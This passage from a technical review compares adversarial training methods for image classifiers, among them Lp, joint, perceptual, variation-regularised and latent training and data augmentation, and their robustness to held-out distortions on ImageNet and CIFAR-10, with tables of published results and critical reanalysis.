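In the transfer study, Kang and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on each type and size of attack and measured each network's accuracy against all 32 attacks. Since the sizes of different attacks aren't comparable, they drew only conclusions that hold however one matches the sizes.

Training on elastic attacks transferred worst. At sizes of 4 and above, it generally made networks more accurate against elastic attacks of those sizes but less accurate against all the other attacks, so choosing different sizes would not remove the conflict.

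Kang and colleagues compared networks trained on L2 at sizes 300 to 4,800 with networks trained on L∞ at sizes 1 to 16. The L2-trained networks were slightly less accurate against L∞ attacks and more accurate against all the others. The gains on L1, JPEG and elastic are more interesting than the gain on L2, which L2 training should improve anyway. Against the stronger half of the attacks, a single network trained on L2 at 4,800 matched or beat the L∞-trained networks, even when the L∞ training size could differ for each attack. They call L2 training "weakly better" and treat the result as some evidence in its favour.

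The August study was larger, testing 87 adversarially trained networks against 87 attacks of ten types. Every kind of training left networks with low UAR scores against several distortions it had not included. Fog was the hardest to defend against without training on it, and Kang and colleagues got a high UAR against it only by doing so. Robustness did not always transfer even within the Lp family, as training on L∞ reduced robustness to L1. Kang and colleagues report that adversarial training typically helps at small distortion sizes and hurts at larger ones.

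They repeated part of the grid with new random seeds and reran the tests with 50 attack steps instead of 200. Neither change made much difference. But they mention an L∞-trained network that had looked robust to L2 attacks until Haifeng Qian and Mark Wegman attacked it with a million PGD steps. If this is common, robustness transfers even less than the grid suggests.

### When stronger L∞ training stops helping

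The turning point is clearest in the scores for the 2020 suite. The table gives results for six networks trained on L∞ attacks of increasing size. An undefended network has an mUAR of 14.0.

| L∞ training size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAR against L∞ | 46.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 | 82.6 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| mUAR (six held-out attacks) | 30.7 | 36.9 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 37.5 | 31.8 |

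Both scores rise up to a training size of 4, where mUAR is three times that of the undefended network, even though training included none of the six attacks. Between 4 and 16, UAR against L∞ rises another 17 points while mUAR falls almost 5. At size 32, mUAR is about the same as at size 1. The network is still much more robust than an undefended one, but a developer who looked only at the L∞ score would choose a training size of 16 and lose some protection against the other attacks.

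The ATA values of the six held-out attacks average about 66%, so an mUAR of 42.3 corresponds to roughly 28% accuracy and an mUAR of 14.0 to roughly 9%. The network trained at size 32 averages about 53% accuracy over the six L∞ sizes but about 21% over the held-out attacks.

Training on L2 attacks does better than training on L∞ attacks, with an mUAR of up to 50.7, or about 34% accuracy. Fog is the only attack it doesn't help much against. Kang and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that L∞ training overfits the network to L∞ attacks.

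Stronger training doesn't always make transfer worse. The following scores are for networks that trained on L1 or Elastic alone:

| Training attack and size | UAR against the same attack | UAR against L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| L1, 76,500 | 70 | 50 |
| L1, 153,000 | 81 | 54 |
| L1, 306,000 | 87 | 59 |
| Elastic, 2 | 68 | 37 |
| Elastic, 4 | 81 | 36 |
| Elastic, 8 | 91 | 31 |

Stronger L1 training also improves robustness to L∞. The strongest L1-trained network in the table resists L∞ attacks about as well as a network trained on L∞ at size 2. With Elastic training, each gain against Elastic comes with a small loss against L∞. Whether stronger training helps or hurts against a held-out attack therefore depends on how that attack relates to the one used in training.

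### Results on the rebuilt suite

Kaufmann and colleagues tested an undefended ResNet-50, one trained on L∞ attacks of size 8/255, and one trained on L2 attacks of size 5. These sizes assume colour values from 0 to 1. They also tested two more modern networks, the convolutional ConvNeXt-base and the vision transformer ViT-base, both trained on L∞ attacks of size 4/255. All figures are percentages, and the L∞ attack in the second row has a size of 4/255.

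| Attack | ResNet-50, undefended | ResNet-50, L∞ | ResNet-50, L2 | ConvNeXt-base, L∞ | ViT-base, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 76.1 | 76.8 |
| L∞ | 0.0 | 38.9 | 34.1 | 58.0 | 57.1 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 47.9 | 47.2 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 30.2 | 27.1 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 23.8 | 26.3 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 39.0 | 52.6 |
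| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 11.9 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 12.8 | 19.5 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| **UA2** | **1.6** | **10.0** | **13.9** | **22.3** | **25.8** |

For ResNet-50, L∞ training raises UA2 about sixfold but lowers accuracy on undistorted images by 21.6 points. Wood, Snow and Glitch account for 70% of the total improvement over the eight attacks, while accuracy under Gabor and Kaleidoscope rises by less than one point. An evaluation limited to L∞ would show 38.9% accuracy but would not reveal that the network misclassifies almost every image under those two distortions.

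Kaufmann and colleagues conclude from the UA2 scores that L2 training outperforms L∞ training, and they recommend it as the stronger baseline. However, the whole advantage comes from JPEG, under which the L2-trained network has 39.7% accuracy and the L∞-trained one has 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, accuracy averages 10.4% for L∞ training and 10.2% for L2 training. Kaufmann and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows from their per-attack figures. L∞ training's lead on Wood and Glitch offsets L2 training's lead on Pixel and Gabor.

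The JPEG attack may have been hardly unforeseen for the L2-trained network, because the L2 training limit seems to cover every change the attack can make. This assumes that the attack's limit of 3/255 applies to coefficients on the same colour scale, and it ignores the conversion between colour systems. If every one of the 150,528 coefficients changes by 3/255, the L2 norm of the change is 3/255 · √150,528, or about 4.6, just inside the limit of 5 used in the L2 training. The L∞ training did not cover the attack under the same assumptions, since the attack can move a single pixel by about 21 of 255 levels, well beyond the L∞ limit of 8.

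The ResNet-50 trained on L∞ also does unusually badly under JPEG, where it keeps only 18% of its L∞ accuracy. ConvNeXt-base keeps 67% and ViT-base keeps 92%. A Swin-small, another transformer trained on L∞ at 4/255, keeps 78%. If the ResNet-50 had kept two-thirds, like ConvNeXt-base, its UA2 would have been about 12.4, and L2 training's lead would have shrunk to 1.5 points. The ResNet-50's larger drop might come from its architecture, its larger training size or something particular to this network.

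The 2023 result is therefore weak support for L2 training in general. The 2019 evidence is broader, because the L2-trained networks in the transfer study did better against L1, JPEG and elastic across a range of training sizes. On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, Kaufmann and colleagues report a UA2 of 17.5 for L∞ training at 8/255 and 25.0 for L2 training at 4,800/255, compared with 3.2 for an undefended network. But the L2-trained network lost 8 more points of accuracy on undistorted images than the L∞-trained one, and JPEG might account for much of its lead in UA2 too.

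They also varied the training size on the full ImageNet:

| Training | Accuracy, undistorted | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 2/255 | 69.1 | 6.4 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 63.9 | 7.9 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 54.5 | 10.0 |
| L2, 1 | 69.1 | 6.4 |
| L2, 3 | 62.8 | 12.2 |
| L2, 5 | 56.1 | 13.9 |

UA2 rises steadily down each half of the table, which shows no sign of the harm that Kang and colleagues found. But the largest L∞ training size here, 8/255, corresponds to 8 in the 2020 table, where mUAR had only just stopped rising. Finding out whether UA2 also falls would require training at 16/255 or 32/255.

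The modern networks do much better. A ConvNeXt of the same size without adversarial training has 83.8% accuracy on undistorted pictures and a UA2 of 9.7, so L∞ training more than doubled the UA2 while lowering accuracy on undistorted pictures by less than 8 points. Among the adversarially trained networks that Kaufmann and colleagues tested, those with higher Lp robustness tend to have a higher UA2. But accuracy still varies widely between attacks. The L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base labels 58% of pictures correctly under L∞, 47.9% under Wood and 2.5% under Kaleidoscope. Under Glitch, both modern networks do slightly worse than the L∞-trained ResNet-50.

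### Results on CIFAR-10

Lp training looks more successful on CIFAR-10-UA. Kaufmann and colleagues mostly used WideResNet-28-10, a wide ResNet, for these tests. The models in the last two rows were trained on a set of synthetic images a thousand times larger than CIFAR-10.

| Training | Accuracy, undistorted | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 7.4 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| L∞, 8/255 (three networks) | 84.3 to 86.5 | 39.8 to 41.5 |
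| L2, 1 | 82.3 | 45.8 |
| L2, 2 | 95.5 | 21.4 |
| L∞, 4/255, artificial pictures | 92.4 | 51.5 |
| L2, 0.5, artificial pictures | 95.2 | 51.2 |

L∞ training raises UA2 more than fivefold and lowers ordinary accuracy by about ten points. The scores are much higher than on ImageNet, as one would expect with only ten classes.

L2 training leads by about four points on the ordinary data, but the lead disappears with the artificial pictures. The row for L2 at size 2 is probably an error. Training at size 1 lowered accuracy on undistorted pictures to 82.3%, so doubling the size should not bring it back to 95.5%, almost the level of an undefended network. High accuracy on undistorted pictures and low UA2 would fit a much smaller training size.

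Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested CIFAR-10 networks against Lp attacks and against rotations and shifts, which the suites leave out. The spatial attack could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels, and it tried all such combinations. The figures marked "about" for L∞ and spatial training are calculated from averages in the paper.

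| Training | Accuracy under L∞ | Under L1 | Under rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| L∞ | 71.0 | about 19 | about 9 |
| L1 | 53.4 | about 66 | |
| Rotation and shift | 0.0 | | about 83 |

L∞ training adds only about three points against rotations and shifts, and training on rotations and shifts adds nothing against L∞. An L1-trained network keeps most of its robustness when the attack changes to L∞, but an L∞-trained network loses most of its robustness when the attack changes to L1. The L1-trained networks on ImageNet-100 also score well against L∞.

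### Learning a trick that works for one distortion

A network can learn a defense that works only because of the limits on the attack it was trained against. Tramèr and Boneh found an unusually clear example on MNIST, a set of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on L∞ attacks of size 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It reached 91.4% accuracy under those attacks but only 11.3% under L2 attacks of size 2, where an undefended network reached 8.5%.

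The first layer of the network explains this. A few of its filters had learned to compute

max(0, α · (x − 0.3))

where x is the brightness of a pixel and α is a positive constant. The output is zero until the pixel is brighter than 0.3. Most pixels in MNIST are pure black, and an L∞ attacker can raise them to 0.3 at most, so these filters never respond to the attack on the background. An L2 attacker with a limit of 2 can turn four black pixels completely white, which the filters pass on at full strength. The threshold is thus a perfect answer to one kind of limit and useless against another.

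The threshold also masks the gradient that PGD needs, because the filter's output is the same for any brightness below 0.3. The network had high accuracy against PGD with L1 and L2 limits, but Tramèr and Boneh exposed its weakness with attacks that don't use gradients.

Photographs have few pixels that are exactly black or white, so an ImageNet network can't use this threshold. But the 2020 scores fit the same general explanation. Between training sizes 4 and 16, the network learned something that helped it against L∞ attacks and hurt it against others, as one would expect if it was adapting to the shape of the L∞ limit.

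### Losing ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on undistorted pictures. If an attacker may leave a picture unchanged, every picture the network already mislabels also counts as a failure under attack. A network with 54.5% accuracy on undistorted pictures therefore starts 21.6 percentage points behind one with 76.1%.

When distortions are random, the Lp-trained networks score lower than the undefended one because they start with lower accuracy on undistorted pictures. Kaufmann and colleagues applied the eight core distortions without optimising them, and average accuracy was 55.2% for the undefended ResNet-50, 43.2% for the L2-trained one and 40.6% for the L∞-trained one. This is almost the reverse of their ranking under optimised attacks. These figures are 73%, 77% and 74% of each network's accuracy on undistorted pictures, so the trained networks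 are no more sensitive to random distortions than the undefended one. They also make more errors on ImageNet-C, the benchmark of ordinary image damage, where the error score rises from 76.7 for the undefended network to 85.1 with L∞ training and 89.0 with L2 training.

In August 2019, Kang and colleagues tested their adversarially trained networks on a hundred-class version of ImageNet-C, with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Training on small distortions generally raised average accuracy, but training on large ones often lowered it, which they attributed mainly to lower accuracy on clean images. Accuracy fell even when the training attack and the corruption were of the same type. Stronger training on the JPEG attack improved robustness to that attack but lowered accuracy on ordinary JPEG-compressed images, though it stayed above that of an undefended network.

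Lost accuracy on undistorted pictures explains much less of the poor performance against optimised attacks. The L∞-trained ResNet-50 labels 54.5% of undistorted pictures correctly but only 0.7% under Kaleidoscope and 1.2% under Gabor, so it fails on many pictures that it can otherwise recognise. The network trained at L∞ size 32 averaged about 53% under L∞ attacks, and presumably at least that on undistorted pictures, but only about 21% on the held-out attacks. Lost ordinary accuracy may partly explain the drop in mUAR at the largest training sizes, because mild distortions count heavily in that score, but most of the gap between L∞ and the held-out attacks needs another explanation.

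### A proof that two kinds of robustness can conflict

The conflict may also lie in the data. If the features that survive one attack are the ones another attack destroys, no training method can produce a network that withstands both. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this happens for a simple kind of artificial data, which they adapted from earlier work by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues.

Each example in this data set has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of d + 1 numbers:

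- a strong feature x₀, drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1/α
- d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d

With α = 2 and d = 200, the strong feature averages +1 or −1 and has a standard deviation of 0.5. Each weak feature averages only +0.14 or −0.14, so one alone predicts the label poorly. But their sum is as informative as the strong feature, and a classifier that uses only the sum or only the strong feature is right about 98% of the time.

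An L∞ attacker with a limit of 2η, or 0.28, can shift every weak feature from an average of +0.14 to −0.14. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the opposite label. The attack barely affects the strong feature, so a classifier that relies on it still has an error rate of at most 8%.

The spatial attacker moves features instead of changing their values. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid and let the attacker move the strong one to any of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. A classifier can keep its error rate to at most 5% under this attack by ignoring those 49 positions and adding up the weak features elsewhere, but the L∞ attacker easily defeats that classifier.

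The proof that no classifier withstands both attacks begins with the spatial attacker and an example labelled +1:

1. The attacker swaps the strong feature with the value at a randomly chosen position among the N. Among so many noisy values, the strong one is hard to find. The resulting distribution differs from one with no strong feature at all by an amount of order 1/√N.
2. The same would be true if the strong feature had pointed to −1. After the swap, the two cases look almost the same, so the attacker can reverse the swap as if the strong feature had pointed to −1 from the beginning. In effect, the attacker finds a weak feature that happens to have a value near −1 and puts it in the strong feature's place.
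3. The attacked example now has a strong feature that points to −1 and weak features that point to +1. An L∞ attack on an example labelled −1 gives the same combination, because it flips the weak features and can leave the strong one alone.

A classifier therefore sees nearly the same distribution in both cases, but the correct answers are opposite. Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The accuracies under the two attacks can add up to at most 1, plus a small term of order 1/√N, so

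average error over the two attacks ≥ 1/2 − O(1/√N)

For N = 49, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, Tramèr and Boneh estimated numerically that the average error must be at least about 0.425, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Yet for each attack on its own, some classifier has an error below 0.1.

They prove a similar result for L∞ and L1 attacks when the strong feature is always +1 or −1. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip this feature directly instead of hiding it. The bound is then 1/2, with no correction term.

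The theorem shows that a conflict is possible, but it doesn't prove that one exists for photographs. Its weak features are independent and interchangeable, whereas neighbouring pixels are closely related and a real shift moves all of them together. The L∞ limit is also just large enough to flip every weak feature, and a smaller limit would leave some information in them. Tramèr and Boneh say that their data are much simpler than real images. They hypothesize that today's networks are vulnerable because they rely on superficial statistics that share some properties with this model.

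The limit must be looser for real pictures than in the theorem, because people recognise objects despite small shifts and small changes in colour. A CIFAR-10 network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on both L∞ and spatial attacks averaged 73% accuracy over the two. The theorem also covers only two pairings, L∞ with L1 and L∞ with spatial attacks. Elastic is closely related to the spatial attack, but the proof doesn't cover Gabor noise, fog or coloured polygons.

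### Stronger and newer robust classifiers

Since 2023, L∞-trained classifiers have continued to improve against L∞ attacks, but the evidence about other distortions is mostly indirect. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) compares defences under several kinds of perturbation limit and reports that adversarially trained networks are effective only against the attacks they trained on. It proposes a rival defence that cleans images before classification, so its choice of comparisons deserves some caution. But adversarially trained networks did better than the other cleaning defences when the attack's search procedure changed and the L∞ limit stayed the same. This fits the earlier conclusion of Mądry and colleagues about different ways of searching one set of changes.

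In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four strong ImageNet classifiers trained on L∞ attacks of size 4/255. Under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of attacks, the classifiers' accuracy ranges from 42.2% for a ResNet-101 to 62.3% for a Swin-L transformer. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

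Each classifier agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average over all four classifiers had to be 50%, because the two in each pair always gave opposite answers and so exactly one agreed with the person. The more informative result is that none of them stood out, even though the Swin-L's robust accuracy is 20 points higher than the ResNet-101's.

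Seventeen other robust classifiers, which played no part in making the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This gap suggests that current L∞-trained networks still use different cues from people once a picture changes in ways that an L∞ limit doesn't describe. The figures don't measure accuracy under a held-out attack, however, because the pictures have no undistorted original and Reznik and colleagues chose ones that robust classifiers disagreed about.

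The closest direct evidence is still the 2023 test of ConvNeXt-base and ViT-base, which belong to the same families as two of these four classifiers and were trained with the same L∞ limit. Both did well against L∞ attacks but poorly against Glitch, Pixel and Kaleidoscope.

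## What raises robustness to held-out attacks?

Training on one Lp attack can leave a network vulnerable to other distortions, so one remedy is to train on more than one attack. Other approaches change what the network learns from a single attack, or use altered images, more data or larger networks instead of attacks.

### Training on several attacks at once

Kang and colleagues tried joint training on ImageNet-100 with a rule from Tramèr and Boneh. At each step, they attacked every picture in two ways and trained the network on whichever version gave the higher loss. Running both attacks doubles the computation.

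They began with L2 and L∞, which the 2020 rules allow developers to use. The five columns correspond to L∞ sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

| Size of the L2 attack | 300 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mUAR, L2 alone | 33.3 | 40.0 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 50.5 |
| mUAR, L2 and L∞ | 33.6 | 41.0 | 46.9 | 50.8 | 50.9 |
| UAR against L∞, L2 alone | 49.7 | 61.9 | 72.9 | 79.6 | 80.4 |
| UAR against L∞, L2 and L∞ | 50.3 | 62.8 | 72.9 | 80.0 | 81.5 |

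The best mUAR rises only from 50.7 to 50.9. More surprisingly, the jointly trained networks are hardly better against L∞, although it was one of their two training attacks. This is probably because the L2 version nearly always had the higher loss. Judging by ATA, the L2 attack is more damaging in all five pairs. At sizes 2,400 and 8, for example, ATA is 59.1 for L2 and 66.9 for L∞. If so, the rule would discard most of the L∞ images, and joint training would amount to L2 training with twice the computation.

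Adding L∞ attacks to L1 training reduced robustness to both. A network trained on L1 alone at size 306,000 has a UAR of 87 against L1 and 59 against L∞. With L∞ attacks of size 8 added to its training, the scores fall to 62 and 44. A conflict between the two attacks can't fully explain the drop, because training on L1 alone found a solution that does better against both.

With Elastic as the second attack, the results are erratic:

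| Training sizes (L∞, Elastic) | UAR against L∞ | UAR against Elastic | UAR against Elastic, trained on Elastic alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 68 | 63 | 68 |
| 8 and 4 | 35 | 65 | 81 |
| 16 and 8 | 69 | 43 | 91 |

The second network behaves much like one trained on Elastic alone, which scores 36 against L∞, while the third behaves much more like one trained on L∞. L1 and Elastic are among the six test attacks, so these experiments show only how well a network can learn two defences together. Kang and colleagues concluded that plain L2 training was the baseline to beat.

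A more elaborate kind of multi-attack training does better on the 2023 suite. Divyam Madaan and colleagues (2021) train the classifier alongside a second network, the Meta Noise Generator, which learns to produce the noise that best prepares the classifier for several Lp attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 51.1 on CIFAR-10-UA for a WideResNet-28-10 trained this way, and 88.9% accuracy on undistorted images.

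The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. In their main text, Kaufmann and colleagues compare the Meta Noise network's score of 51.1 with 21.4, which they describe as the best Lp result, but the table with these scores also lists an L∞-trained network at 39.8. Another of their tables lists 45.8 for L2 training at size 1, which reduces the lead to 5.3 points. The Meta Noise network also labels 6.6% more of the undistorted pictures correctly than that L2-trained network.

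### Perceptual adversarial training

Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi proposed in 2020 to replace the Lp limit with an estimate of how different two pictures look to a person. The estimate comes from a neural network. One feeds both pictures to an image classifier, collects the activations of its hidden layers in a long list φ, and measures the distance between the two lists:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

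Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) searches for the worst picture within a small distance d of the original and trains the network on it. The distance is a version of LPIPS, which compares network activations and agrees with human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. A one-pixel sideways shift is usually a large change in Lp terms, but it should have less effect on the layers that respond to a car's wheels and windows. The pictures within distance d therefore include slight warps and changes of colour as well as small Lp changes.

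Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, point out that PAT's perceptual attack was stronger than any of the attacks Laidlaw and colleagues used as tests, and that the set of images it could produce contained a large part of theirs. Success on those early tests shows that one kind of training can protect against several known attacks, but it is weaker evidence of robustness to attacks outside that set. The 2023 suite is probably a harder test, because its wood rings and coloured polygons are easy to see and many should lie well beyond a small perceptual limit.

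Kaufmann and colleagues tested PAT with ResNet-50s on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. The last column divides UA2 by accuracy on undistorted pictures.

| Training | Accuracy, undistorted | UA2 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 3.2 | 4% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 79.7 | 17.5 | 22% |
| L2, 4,800/255 | 71.6 | 25.0 | 35% |
| PAT | 75.0 | 26.2 | 35% |
| PAT with variation regularisation | 69.4 | 29.5 | 43% |

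PAT leads L2 training by 1.2 points. The main text again uses a weaker baseline, which scores 22.6 and makes the lead look three times as large. Under attack, both networks keep the same share of their accuracy on undistorted pictures, so PAT's lead may come entirely from its higher accuracy on those pictures. L2 training with smaller perturbations might have closed the gap. In the 2020 results, halving the perturbation size from 4,800 to 2,400 raised accuracy on undistorted pictures from 68.3% to 76.8% and left mUAR almost unchanged.

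PAT also provides less robustness to perceptual attacks than one would expect. Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train a CIFAR-10 network with a perceptual limit of 1, then attacked the network with their strongest search method at a limit of 0.5. The network classified only 9.8% of the attacked images correctly. The search that generates PAT's training images evidently misses many changes within the limit that cause misclassification.

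### Variation regularisation

The last row of the table adds a method that Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal derived from a theorem. They asked when robustness to a known set of changes, S, carries over to a wider set, T, that contains S. For the Wood attack, for example, T can be S plus every picture the attack can produce.

They split a network into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g. The variation over a set is the largest distance between the features of two permitted versions of the same picture, averaged over pictures:

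V(h, T) = average over x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

The theorem then limits how much worse T can be than S:

average loss under T − average loss under S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

Here σ is the most that the output of g can move when the features move by one unit, and ρ is the most that the loss can change when the output moves by one unit. In the proof, the worst pictures in S and T both belong to T, so the distance between their features can't exceed the variation for the original picture. Multiplying this distance by σ bounds the difference in output, and multiplying again by ρ bounds the difference in loss.

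In most of their experiments, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal treat the whole network as h, so σ is 1. For the usual classification loss, ρ is at most √2 (about 1.41). If the variation over T is 0.5, the average loss under T can exceed the loss under S by at most 0.71. For comparison, guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3.

The developer doesn't know T, however, and so can't calculate V(h, T). Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal get round this by assuming an expansion function s, with

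V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every network the developer might train. If such a function exists, reducing the variation over the known set also tightens the limit for the unknown one. For a linear feature extractor, doubling the size of an L∞ attack exactly doubles the variation, so s(v) = 2v works. They prove that a linear s also exists between different Lp attacks, as long as the extractor doesn't stretch some directions vastly more than others. No such function exists if S contains only the undistorted picture, because the variation over S is then zero for every network, however fragile.

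The evidence for real networks is experimental. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal measured the variation at 315 points during the training of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, and all the measurements lay below a line with a fairly small slope. They tested only L∞ and L2 attacks. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose and that nobody knows whether expansion functions exist for neural networks. A network's output might barely change when every pixel changes slightly, yet change greatly when a large coloured polygon is added. Low variation over S would then offer little protection against Kaleidoscope.

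The training method adds the variation over S to the usual objective:

average of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) + λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

PGD finds the second maximum by perturbing two copies of the image at once, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the accuracy of an L2-trained ResNet-18 from 0.8% to 34.4% under the warping attack of Chaowei Xiao and colleagues, from which the suites' Elastic attack is derived. Accuracy on undistorted images fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. It fell much further for a WideResNet-28-10 trained on L∞, from 85.9% to 72.7%.

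Combined with PAT, the penalty raised accuracy under the powerful perceptual search from 9.8% to 30.8% without reducing accuracy on undistorted CIFAR-10 images. On the hundred-class subset of ImageNet, UA2 rose by 3.3 points, but accuracy on undistorted images fell by 5.6 points.

### Regularisation on the core attacks

A later experiment shows which attacks this kind of penalty helps against. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 against L2 or L∞ attacks alone, so all eight core attacks were held out. They compared variation regularisation with a simpler penalty of their own, adversarial L2 regularisation, which measures how far an attack can move the network's output from its output on the undistorted image. They also tried random noise in place of the attack, which removes the need to search for a damaging distortion.

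The fourth column below averages the separate results for the eight core attacks. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all twelve attacks, which are the eight core attacks plus L2, L∞, Xiao's warp and a recolouring attack.

| Training | Penalty | Accuracy, undistorted | Mean of core attacks | Xiao's warp | All twelve attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
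| L2 | None | 91.1 | 49.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| L2 | Variation | 90.0 | 52.5 | 13.4 | 5.4 |
| L2 | Adversarial L2 | 89.6 | 51.8 | 17.4 | 5.9 |
| L2 | Uniform noise | 88.3 | 51.2 | 26.2 | 6.2 |
| L∞ | None | 85.5 | 51.4 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| L∞ | Variation | 82.6 | 51.9 | 19.0 | 5.1 |
| L∞ | Adversarial L2 | 83.2 | 51.3 | 19.5 | 5.5 |
| L∞ | Uniform noise | 78.0 | 50.8 | 42.3 | 8.4 |

The penalties greatly improve accuracy under Xiao's warp, but they add at most three points to mean accuracy under the core attacks after L2 training and barely change it after L∞ training. Adding uniform noise to L∞ training raises accuracy under Xiao's warp by 36 points but lowers accuracy under Elastic, the suite's own warping attack, from 51.0% to 49.2%. A developer who tested only on Xiao's warp would greatly overestimate how much the penalty helps against warping in general.

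These means aren't comparable with the UA2 scores from Kaufmann and colleagues, who measured 39.8 to 41.5 for the same architecture trained on L∞ at the same size. Their scores are about ten points lower, so the two teams must have trained the networks or run the attacks differently.

### Attacking a hidden layer during training

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, let the attacker alter the network's internal activations instead of the picture. If f is the first part of the network and g the rest, training solves

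minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

Latent adversarial training differs from ordinary adversarial training only in where δ is applied. Later layers represent a picture more compactly and abstractly than pixels do, so one change to the activations might correspond to many different changes to the picture, including unforeseen ones. Some altered activations correspond to no possible picture, so the attacker in training has more freedom than a real one would. In terms of the theorem above, variation regularisation is meant to stop the features from moving, whereas latent adversarial training makes the rest of the network tolerate the movement.

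Casper and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 for one pass through the training data. They had first planted eight trojans in it, hidden triggers that cause a particular wrong answer, to see whether the fine-tuning would also remove them. They compared training with latent attacks on the last activations before the final pooling step, ordinary adversarial training, and training with random changes to the same activations. They tested the models on 18 attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' repository, leaving out two standard Lp attacks that resemble the training.

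The comparison included networks trained with each method at several values of ε and saved at several points during training. Each network was plotted by its change in ordinary accuracy and its change in accuracy under the 18 attacks. Every network on the Pareto frontier, the set of networks that no other network beats on both measures, was trained with latent adversarial training. Measured by the area under this frontier, the improvement from latent adversarial training was 68% greater than that from ordinary adversarial training.

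The 68% is a ratio of two gains, so it does not measure how many images the best network classifies correctly. The frontier also consists of networks selected by their results on the test attacks. A developer facing unknown attacks would have to choose ε, the layer and the stopping point without those results. Casper and colleagues found the method sensitive to the choice of layer and less predictable than ordinary adversarial training.

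In most of Casper and colleagues' runs, ordinary adversarial training made the network less robust to the 18 attacks, but Kaufmann and colleagues found that L∞ training raised a ResNet-50's UA2 sixfold. Casper and colleagues see no contradiction, because robustness improved in some of their own runs. The short training may also explain part of the difference, since after one pass a network could already have lost some ordinary accuracy without having gained much robustness.

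### Altering the training pictures at random

Data augmentation trains a network on randomly altered copies of its pictures, with no attacker involved. Kang and colleagues tested three forms of it in 2020. Stylized ImageNet repaints the training pictures in other artistic styles so that networks rely less on texture. Patch Gaussian adds random noise to a small part of each picture. AugMix passes each picture through several random chains of simple operations, such as rotation and shearing, and blends the results. The scores are for ResNet-50s, with UAR for each of the six held-out attacks:

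| Augmentation | Accuracy, undistorted | L1 | Elastic | JPEG | Fog | Snow | Gabor | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 20.1 | 24.9 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 4.9 | 13.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 94.6 | 22.8 | 26.0 | 1.8 | 16.2 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Patch Gaussian | 93.6 | 27.4 | 28.2 | 1.8 | 23.9 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 16.2 |
| AugMix | 95.1 | 34.3 | 38.8 | 1.8 | 28.6 | 24.7 | 11.1 | 23.2 |

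AugMix raises mUAR by ten points and slightly improves ordinary accuracy. It helps nearly as much against fog and snow, which it doesn't imitate, as against Elastic, where its rotations and shears might explain the gain. But no augmentation changes the score against JPEG.

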